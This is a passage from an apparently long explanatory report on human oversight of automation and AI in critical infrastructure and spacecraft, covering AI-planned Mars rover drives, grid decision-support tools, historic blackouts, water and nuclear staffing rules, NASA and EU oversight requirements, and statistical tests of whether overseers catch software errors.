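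The rover's team has gone less far with language models. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. Human planners normally choose the waypoints, the places where the rover takes up its next instructions. For these drives, Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then proposed a complete path.

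Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the developer's account of how the drive was planned. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory supplied data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

The engineers first ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, which checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands would work with the rover's software and to predict hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Pictures from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely.

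The drivers could improve the route because they had evidence that the model lacked. The station crew with the bad buffer container didn't have this advantage because their software did not include the real fault. Anyone checking a language model's repair plan on a spacecraft would also need information from outside the model, such as a camera image, a gauge reading or a water sample.

The engineers estimate that Claude could halve their route-planning time. Two AI-planned drives are too few to show how often it would propose a dangerous route, and a mistake can end a mission. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out. In August 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) still described the AI-planned drives as a 2025 test.

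Checking was also easier because the engineers had time. The rover could stay parked while they ran the simulation and studied the pictures, and they could have put off a doubtful drive until another day. A crew with a freezing cooling loop would have to check a proposed repair within minutes while also responding to the alarms.

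## How do power, water and nuclear plants divide the work?

Utilities have shared control between people and software for decades. In power grids, waterworks and nuclear plants, automatic devices handle whatever happens too fast for a person, and people make most of the other decisions. The three differ in how long a person has to decide and in what the equipment does if nobody answers. The typical arrangements are:

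| | Power grid | Waterworks | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software acts alone** | Disconnects faulty lines | Adjusts doses and pumps, stops treatment | Shuts down the reactor, starts emergency cooling |
| **A person decides** | Switching and rescheduling | Changes to treatment, restart after a serious alarm | Most procedure steps, restart |
| **Time to decide** | Minutes after a failure, up to a day when planning | Usually hours | Often at least 30 minutes, by design |
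| **If nobody answers** | More lines may fail and the blackout may spread | Treatment stops and customers use stored water | The reactor stays off but still needs cooling |

### Software that recommends switching

A power line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and it may touch a tree. A protective device then disconnects the line within a fraction of a second. The current shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn.

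Grid operators call overloads congestion and try to prevent them hours in advance. They can reroute power by changing the connections inside a substation, or reschedule how much each power station produces. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes the pressures at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Its operators have to piece together information from many separate systems, and they have less time to find the best remedy as unexpected congestion becomes more common.

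Operators can prepare some remedies before anything fails. *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022) explains that European rules allow a temporary overload after a failure if operators have already planned how to return the grid to a safe state. North American rules allow an automatic scheme to apply the remedy. Either way, people make the difficult decision in advance. They have to revise these plans more often as wind and solar power make the grid less predictable.

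TenneT's GridOptions was one of the first AI tools used in the control room of a high-voltage grid. It looks for congestion up to 24 hours ahead. According to Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, it offers several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Its designers hoped this would make operators less likely to accept or reject its advice without thinking.

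The operator first checks the default plan to find which lines are congested and at what hours. The operator then compares the alternatives from GridOptions and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to change. The tool cannot operate the switches, so the operator has to organise the work with colleagues and give switching instructions by telephone.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and nobody failed a task. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. The operators' trust in AI tools averaged a moderate 69 out of 100.

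Three of the operators then used the tool freely on larger tasks and rated its workload as minimal and its usability at 92 out of 100. However, the researchers had picked two of the three for doing so well on the first tasks, and two of the five researchers worked for TenneT. Viebahn and colleagues also point out that the tool never gave a poor plan during the test. The study therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they would notice a poor plan.

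### The AI4REALNET project

The TenneT study was part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out three ways for people and AI to share control. In the first, AI offers advice and a person takes every action. In the second, both can decide and act, so each has to know what the other is doing. In the third, AI runs whole functions, and people can step in and control the details if something fails.

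GridOptions uses only the first. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable, robust and understandable before TenneT tries the others. They also suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, and alerting them when the tool recommends something for the first time. With such alerts, operators would know which plans need the most careful check.

*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) reports that the project is also developing software to predict when an AI agent is about to fail. A warning could give an operator time to take over before the agent makes a mistake, provided the predictor doesn't have the same blind spots as the agent. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes a test plan with 12 scenarios and 62 measures, including simulated failures and cyberattacks. Those tests could help fill the gap left by the TenneT study. The project runs until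 March 2027.

Other assistants work much faster. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes one that recommends actions in less than three seconds and leaves the final choice to the operator. At that speed, nearly all the delay comes from people reading the advice, checking it and making telephone calls.

Tools based on language models are also reaching control rooms, mostly for analysis and planning. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account, reports that California's grid operator uses a group of AI agents daily to manage outages. In April 2026, Germany's Fraunhofer institute presented an assistant that analyses the grid without intervening in it, according to VDE (2026). *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes an earlier-stage prototype whose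 agents run simulations for engineers.

### Ohio, August 2003

A well-staffed control room can still lose track of the grid. At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. Its operators were at their desks, but nothing told them that the alarms had failed. A joint US–Canadian task force later reconstructed what happened next:

1. At 2:41 the server that ran the alarms failed, and at 2:54 its backup failed too. The system paged the computer staff automatically.
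2. The computer staff restarted the server by 3:08. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again, and they were not.
3. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies telephoned about problems on the grid, but the operators still did not realise how serious the situation was.
4. At about 3:42 the operators recognised that their computer system was not working properly.
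5. Just before 4:06 another major line disconnected. Within about eight minutes, the blackout had spread across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario, affecting some 50 million people.

The operators were unaware of the alarm failure for 88 of the 112 minutes between the first fault and the final line's disconnection. The task force thought cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider blackout. But to do that in the remaining 24 minutes, the operators would have had to deliberately cut power to their own customers, using a system they had just learned they couldn't rely on.

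In the water laboratory the pager was dead, but in Ohio the page reached the right people, who restored the server without restoring the function the operators needed. A regular test alarm, sent all the way to the operator's screen, would have revealed the problem much sooner.

### Switzerland and Italy, six weeks later

At 3:01 a.m. on 28 September 2003, a major Swiss line carrying power towards Italy touched a tree and disconnected. Operators knew almost at once but still ran out of time. Attempts to reconnect the line failed because the voltages at its two ends were too far out of step for a safe connection. A second line was now overloaded and could carry the extra current for only about 15 minutes.

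According to the European grid operators' investigation, the Swiss coordinators telephoned their Italian counterparts at 3:11 and asked them to import less power. Only 5 of the 15 minutes remained, and the reduction took another 10 and was too small. At 3:25 the second line touched a tree, Italy lost its connections to the rest of Europe within seconds, and almost the whole country was without power a few minutes later.

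*Real-time Curative Actions* uses a case inspired by this blackout to show how an automatic controller could help by repeatedly measuring the state of the grid and adjusting it. This would save the time that people spent on diagnosis and telephone calls, but it would depend on accurate measurements, and an operator would have very little time to correct the controller.

### Waterworks and the on-call operator

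A typical treatment plant adds chemicals that make dirt clump together, filters the water and disinfects it. Automatic controllers adjust the chlorine dose and start pumps when tanks run low. People set the limits and decide on larger changes, such as a different treatment when the river turns muddy.

Stored water gives water operators time to correct errors. In February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, rise on the screen from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and immediately reversed the change. Local officials said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers, and other sensors would have detected the problem first. Officials blamed an intruder, though later accounts suggested an employee might have made the change by mistake.

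Many water plants have nobody on site at night. *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, guidelines from a group of US states and the province of Ontario, sets conditions for running a plant unattended. A certified operator has to be on standby within a reasonable distance and must check the plant in person at least once a day. A major alarm has to stop the plant automatically, and the software may not restart it.

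The ban on automatic restarts is useful when nobody answers a call. The plant stays off, and the town uses stored water until someone arrives and finds the cause. This is safe only until the tanks run dry, because then pressure in the pipes falls and dirty groundwater can seep in.

Proposed language-model agents would add another layer to these controls. For example, an agent could read a storm forecast and the plant's recent data, then recommend a higher dose of the clumping chemical. An operator could check that advice against a sample of river water. Letting the agent change the dose itself would be much riskier, because a mistake that looked plausible could affect the water before anybody checked it.

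### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine security agencies from seven countries published guidance on this problem on 3 December 2025. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, by CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency for infrastructure) and its partners, covers AI in the computer systems that run physical equipment. WaterISAC passed it on to water utilities the next day in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

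The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they are not reliable enough and can hallucinate. According to the guidance, companies typically use language models in their business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models run closer to the equipment, for example to detect early signs of a fault.

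The guidance also states that humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety and recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. If AI only gives advice, staff can put that advice through their usual process for approving changes. If AI changes the controls directly, the company should set limits or use separate sensors to trigger human intervention, because a problem can grow before an operator notices.

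CISA and its partners also want companies to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. They want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. These practical measures matter more than the statement about responsibility. FirstEnergy's operators were responsible for their part of the grid throughout the afternoon, but that did not help them see what was happening. All of the guidance is voluntary.

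### Shutting down a reactor without an operator

Nuclear plants rely on automatic protection more than waterworks do. If temperature, pressure or power crosses a limit, the protection system inserts control rods into the reactor and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Several sensors usually measure the same quantity, and the system acts when enough of their readings cross the limit, so a single faulty sensor can't easily cause or prevent a shutdown.

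A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full output. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three of them melted down. Even after an automatic shutdown, safety can depend on equipment that may also fail.

Designers try to keep operators from having to rush. A common rule in Europe requires a plant to handle an accident for 30 minutes without any action from the control room. The crew can use that time to diagnose the fault and find the right procedure.

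Some plants now have computerised procedures. The simplest show the same text as a paper manual. Others put live readings next to each step and check whether the step's conditions are met, and the most advanced can send commands after the operator approves them. The protection system is separate, so it can still shut down the reactor if the procedure software fails.

### Does every reactor need operators on site?

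In the United States, the older licensing rules set the minimum crew. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. Under a new set of rules, called Part 53, a company instead proposes a staffing plan that suits its design, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to approve it.

*General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (eCFR, 2026) defines two classes of plant under Part 53. A "self-reliant-mitigation" facility has a design that meets the safety criteria without depending on human action. Every other plant is "interaction-dependent". In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) confirmed that a self-reliant plant may or may not have staff present at all times.

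Self-reliant plants still have licensed operators, who work under a general licence. This licence covers anyone who holds the job and has passed an approved training programme and examination. The company runs the programme and reports the operators' names to the NRC each year. The NRC can suspend an individual's licence.

The argument for smaller crews is that a plant needs fewer people if it stays safe without them. Some commenters wanted the NRC to go further. One proposed counting digital controls among the features that protect a self-reliant plant from human error. The NRC refused because it wanted sturdier protection, such as the plant's inherent physical properties or specially engineered safeguards. Another commenter argued that simulator requirements were excessive for operators who had no safety functions to perform, but the NRC kept the requirements.

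Hybrid Power Technologies, by contrast, objected in its comments on the rule. It argued that nuclear plants are so complex that each shift needs one manager on site with authority over all the work. The NRC called this too restrictive and said it would examine people's roles in each plant's design. A fixed rule could force the owner of a simple reactor to employ a manager with little to do, but a case-by-case review may miss a situation in which someone on site has to take charge.

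The NRC's replies also deal with whether operators can notice a problem. Some designers want operators to do other jobs around the site, but a good alarm display in the control room is little use to an operator who is too far away to hear it. The NRC therefore reviews how and where operators work as well as the display.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked for a way to run several distant plants from one control centre. The NRC replied that a person may hold a licence for several comparable plants owned by one company, even if they are in different places. This reply does not approve any particular remote-control arrangement, and a company that proposed one would still have to show that its staff could cope if a storm or network failure affected several plants at once.

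The NRC finished Part 53 in March 2026, more than a year before its deadline, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported. The rule was in the US Code of Federal Regulations by July. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 is optional and that the older licensing routes remain open. On 1 May the NRC also proposed *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), and it is revising its other regulations.

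### What carries over to spacecraft

Reactor protection is a good model for handling a spacecraft's fastest hazards. It acts without waiting for approval and, like the watchdog timers in the water laboratory, does not depend on the software that may have failed. The test for a self-reliant reactor is also useful, because designers must show that the equipment stays safe without human action. A life support system may not be able to do that indefinitely, but its designers could state how many hours it can.

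The European practice of agreeing on remedies before a failure resembles the contingency plans that 3T's developers proposed for crews. A crew could carry an approved list of what to switch off after each major loss of cooling or power, and practise using it. The list would need regular updates because equipment that is expendable one month may be essential the next.

In life support, a ban on automatic restarts like the waterworks' has to depend on what each machine does. It makes sense for a machine that the crew can do without for a day, but leaving ventilation fans off until someone finds out why they stopped may become more dangerous than restarting them.

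Training is harder to transfer to a spacecraft. Operators at interaction-dependent plants under Part 53 must pass an examination at least every 24 months, so someone on a three-year Mars mission would have to take at least one during the voyage. The NRC also requires companies to correct simulator faults promptly, because a simulator that behaves differently from the plant can teach operators the wrong response. A simulator on a spacecraft would need to reflect every repair and worn-out part in the real equipment.

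Utilities also have help that a distant crew would lack. A waterworks can call in another operator or bring water by lorry. TenneT's operators can telephone colleagues in substations, and a damaged nuclear plant can receive pumps and generators from elsewhere. A crew near Mars would have to do all the physical work themselves and carry or make every spare part.

Grid operators can also cut off some customers to save the rest of the system. A crew can switch off experiments in the same way, but it must keep supplying air to everyone on board.

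## How can one tell whether oversight is real?

An inspector can easily check a duty roster, a licence or a stop button, but these don't show whether a person would notice a dangerous command and stop it in time. FirstEnergy's operators were at their desks with the authority to act, and the blackout still spread. To test oversight before an emergency, a team has to decide what an overseer needs and then measure whether the overseer has it.

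### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only with:

- causal power, meaning that some action open to the person would change the outcome
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough to see the risk and choose that action
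- self-control, which someone lacks if they are exhausted or if the job is so dull that their mind wanders
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk

Competence isn't on the list because it works through the other conditions. For example, a trained operator is more likely to understand what the readings mean. Time pressure also works through those conditions, since an operator with only a few seconds to respond can't gather the facts and may not even manage to press the button.

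For life support, it makes sense to test time, competence and freedom to object separately. Tired or distant people often run out of time, and skills fade. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass. An astronaut might also hesitate to stop a machine if that would ruin a colleague's experiment. The five working conditions are therefore power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough time, competence and freedom to object. The engineer whose pager battery died in January 2004 lacked only the facts, but that was enough to make his oversight exist in name only.

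A related idea, "meaningful human control", became popular in debates about autonomous weapons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for it. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons ("tracking"), and it must lead back to a person who understood it and could have influenced it ("tracing"). The paper gives the example of an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When the shop refused someone food, the system had not responded to the constitutional commitment to feed people, and no identifiable person was responsible for the refusal.

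Tracking can hold when nobody is watching. The watchdog timers in the water laboratory shut machines down at night for the reasons the engineers would have given, although no engineer could have acted then. A life support system needs this kind of design for when people are asleep, and a capable overseer for the cases the designers got wrong.

Several people can share oversight, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Sharing helps only if the facts reach the person with the power to act. For a crew near Mars, a warning from specialists on Earth might arrive too late.

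### Green's objection

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if the oversight doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight the policies require. People often follow wrong advice from algorithms and reject good advice.

Green argues that such rules then give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a poor system because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use the system. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an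 algorithm that assessed job seekers, then defended it against criticism by calling it only a "second opinion".

Green would require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could use the system. Green does not propose removing people.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies people caught the software's errors, and some designs help them do so. One kind of software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and on some tasks this made the combined decisions more accurate. Sterz and colleagues therefore warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what would make it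 effective.

Their definition also helps determine who is to blame. They hold that people are morally responsible only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, an operator who never received an alarm is not to blame for missing it, even if the operator was listed as on duty. But Sterz and colleagues caution against treating this philosophical definition as a legal one.

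Both sides have to rely on limited evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on the subject is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that little of it covers how people oversee systems in their real work.

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, police forces and welfare agencies, where people may disagree about the right answer or not learn it for years. An astronaut can often check a diagnosis by reading a gauge or looking at the part. Repairs also require people, so the crew can't be removed. Green's objection still applies to the choice of software. A program that often misdiagnoses faults doesn't become safe because an astronaut has to press "confirm". Green's demand for evidence before adoption is a good rule for spacecraft too, and Sterz and colleagues list what that evidence should cover.

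### NASA's rules on manual control

*NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control their spacecraft wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an early return. They must also be able to override higher-level automation manually, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The spacecraft must alert people to faults in critical equipment, and functions that keep the crew alive must not depend on contact with Earth.

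The exception to the override rule is reasonable, because some processes move too fast for a person to take over safely. But designers and NASA's technical authorities have to decide in advance which processes those are. If they apply the exception too broadly, the crew may be unable to correct the software when its mistakes are most dangerous.

The rules are stricter for flying. Pilots must be able to steer along any path that the flight control system allows, and choosing among options from the automatic guidance does not count as manual control. The spacecraft must also receive one of the top three ratings on the Cooper–Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how easily a craft handles. The standard has no such score for life support and doesn't specify, for instance, how closely an astronaut must be able to control cabin oxygen by hand.

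For missions beyond low Earth orbit, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) keeps the override rule and adds that fault alerts must reach crew members in time wherever they are on board. Before certification, a programme must also analyse likely human errors, test the controls with people, and check the workload of the crew and ground controllers. The required evidence does not include how many of the software's mistakes people catch.

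Manual control can be hard to enforce. In March 2026 NASA's inspector general reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed about whether the Starship lunar lander met the manual control requirement. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) explains that, without a solution before the critical design review, automation could become the only way to land. NASA had already waived the requirement for SpaceX's Crew Dragon, but the company had flown a cargo version for years before Crew Dragon carried people, a record the lunar lander will not have.

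The inspector general also objected that the landers' uncrewed demonstration flights don't have to carry life support equipment. NASA officials called this a careful choice based on risk, cost and schedule. As a result, astronauts may be the first to find out how lunar dust affects the equipment in a landed spacecraft.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the circumstances call for it, overseers must be able to:

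- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. It also leaves out the system's input. This omission matters for life support because people may understand a diagnosis without realising that the software lacked a reading it needed. For example, the program that attributed a fault on the space station to a chiller had no access to the cabin temperature.

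Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. It does not mention spacecraft, but its infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. A tool that only helps a grid operator plan the next day may fall outside this category, even if its advice affects safety indirectly.

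These duties do not apply yet. The original date for Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights group EDRi, criticises the delay for leaving people without important safeguards for longer.

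The two sets of rules cover the five conditions unevenly:

| Condition | NASA's human-rating rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Manual override, with an exception | Power to reject output or stop the system |
| Access to the facts | Fault alerts and status data | Understanding of limits and output |
| Enough time | Workload checks, but no general time limit | No time limit |
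| Competence | Handling score for flying, none for life support | Training, but no pass mark |
| Freedom to object | No test | Authority, but no test of whether people use it |

A company could satisfy every entry in the last column and still not know whether its operators would catch a plausible mistake by the software. NASA's process would reveal more because it includes trials with people, but it sets no minimum for catching such errors.

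### Turning the conditions into measurements

Power is the easiest condition to test. The team sends override commands to the equipment, or a faithful copy of it, and counts how many take effect in time and stay in effect. This should expose what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An automatic controller that reopens a valve after an astronaut closes it would also fail the test.

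The main measure of operators' access to the facts is how long they take to notice a fault. The clock should start when the fault begins, even if the alarm comes later or not at all. After FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, an alarm log would have shown no unanswered alarms, because none were reaching the operators. Testers can measure this time in a drill because they know exactly when they introduced the fault.

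Time to acknowledge is the time from an alarm until a person accepts responsibility for it. Someone may click only to silence the alarm, so the person should also name the fault or the next step. Adding this delay to the travel and repair time shows whether the response fits within the time budget for that fault. The team should report the longest delays as well as the average.

The share of alarms unanswered is

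alarms with no response within the time limit ÷ alarms the software tried to send

The team should count alarms that never arrived because of dead pagers or failed networks, as well as those that did. It should also record false alarms, because people who receive many of them learn to respond more slowly.

To test whether people check the software's advice, trainers can plant wrong diagnoses and count how many the operators catch. They also need to count how many correct diagnoses the operators reject, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error but would be useless as an overseer.

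Operators' manual skills need to be tested after a long period of automation. An operator who has done little manual work for several months could take over a simulated cabin, keep its air within limits and complete a repair. Testers should compare the operator's score with their score at the end of training. They should also record which readings the operator looks at, because checking habits can deteriorate before results do.

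Freedom to object is harder to measure. Managers could run the same fault in two drills and give the correct response a downside in only one of them, such as ending a valuable experiment. If people intervene less often or later in that drill, they may be under pressure to keep quiet. Managers can also check what happened to people who stopped the equipment over a false alarm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a more satisfying job could also make overseers more willing to do it well.

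No single measurement is enough. NASA guidance on trials with people recommends several for the same reason. The conditions also have to hold together. If each of the five held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the time. At least some drills should therefore run the whole way, from the first abnormal reading to the working repair.

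### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

Operators' logs usually show how often they overrode the software, but this rate alone can't show whether they checked its recommendations. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong, and two operators each reject 10, an override rate of 1%. One checks every recommendation and rejects exactly the wrong ones. The other rejects 10 at random without looking, and catches an average of only 0.1 wrong recommendations.

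An operator who never overrides the software may be careless, or the software may have been right every time. The override rate depends on both the software's accuracy and the operator's attention, so we can't tell from the rate alone which explanation is correct.

A high override rate is no better evidence of real oversight than a low one. Green describes European and British guidance warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat its decisions as fully automated. But people can satisfy such a rule by rejecting good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more people in jail. An astronaut who rejected correct valve commands just to look attentive would make the cabin less safe.

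To interpret overrides, a team needs to know which recommendations were wrong. Daily records can't fully show this, because an unnoticed mistake looks like a correct decision until it causes harm. If testers plant the errors themselves, they know from the start which recommendations are wrong.

### How many drills are enough?

Suppose that a team wants to show that operators catch at least 95% of planted errors. If their true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of catching *n* independent errors in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a perfect run has to be long enough that this chance is no more than 5%:

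0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The team therefore needs 59 drills without a miss. If it decides beforehand to allow one miss, it needs 93 drills. To show a catch rate of 99% with the same confidence, it would need 299 without a miss.

Small trials are much weaker evidence than they seem. NASA's guidance recommends at least 10 participants for a trial that verifies a design. That may be enough to find a confusing display, but if each of the 10 caught one planted error, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the catch rate was above 74%. In the second cabin-air experiment, 42 of the 44 people who had already seen the software fail caught its later mistake. That is 95% of them, but at the same confidence level the result shows only that the true rate was above about 86%.

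Real emergencies are too rare to fill the gap. At the space station's average of 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, 59 would take

59 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 35 years

which is longer than people have lived on the station. A crew that correctly handled all five expected on a three-year mission would show only that its success rate was above 55%. Most of those events might not test oversight of the software anyway, since people can catch its mistake only when it makes one. If the software were wrong in half of them, 59 useful cases would take about 70 years.

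Some measurements can use real events. The station averages 29 alarms a year that call for immediate action, so collecting 59 response times would take only about two years. But a team needs simulation to measure whether operators catch wrong diagnoses.

The drills also have to be independent. If one crew practises the same jammed valve 59 times, the result mostly shows that they have learned about that valve. People in the same crew also share training and habits, so their results tend to be similar. A standard approximate correction multiplies the number of drills by

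1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of drills per crew and *r* is the correlation between results within a crew. With five drills per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the team would need about 59 × 1.8 ≈ 106 drills, or 22 crews. It would be better to test many people once each, on different faults.

Spreading the drills out also makes them more realistic. Someone who gets a planted error every week will be looking for the next one, but a crew in space might go months without seeing the software make a serious mistake. Testing astronauts after long, quiet periods would be the most informative, but the results would take the longest to collect.

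Even perfect results in drills are evidence only about the kinds of fault the drills included. Trainers can cover more kinds by drawing faults from real incident records and having outside engineers invent others that the software's developers have not seen.

Engineers already accept this kind of testing for machines. Bayt explains that NASA may require a reliability figure with a confidence limit for a critical part that has no backup. If the crew's safety depends on an astronaut noticing a wrong diagnosis, the same standard would be reasonable for the astronaut and the software together.

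The result would also apply only to the version of the software the team tested. Bayt requires managers to review a spacecraft's certification before each mission and renew it after changes that significantly affect the crew's risk. An update to the diagnosis software could produce different mistakes, which the crew has never practised catching. Before NASA sent an update to a crew on the way to Mars, people on Earth would have to repeat the drills with the new version.
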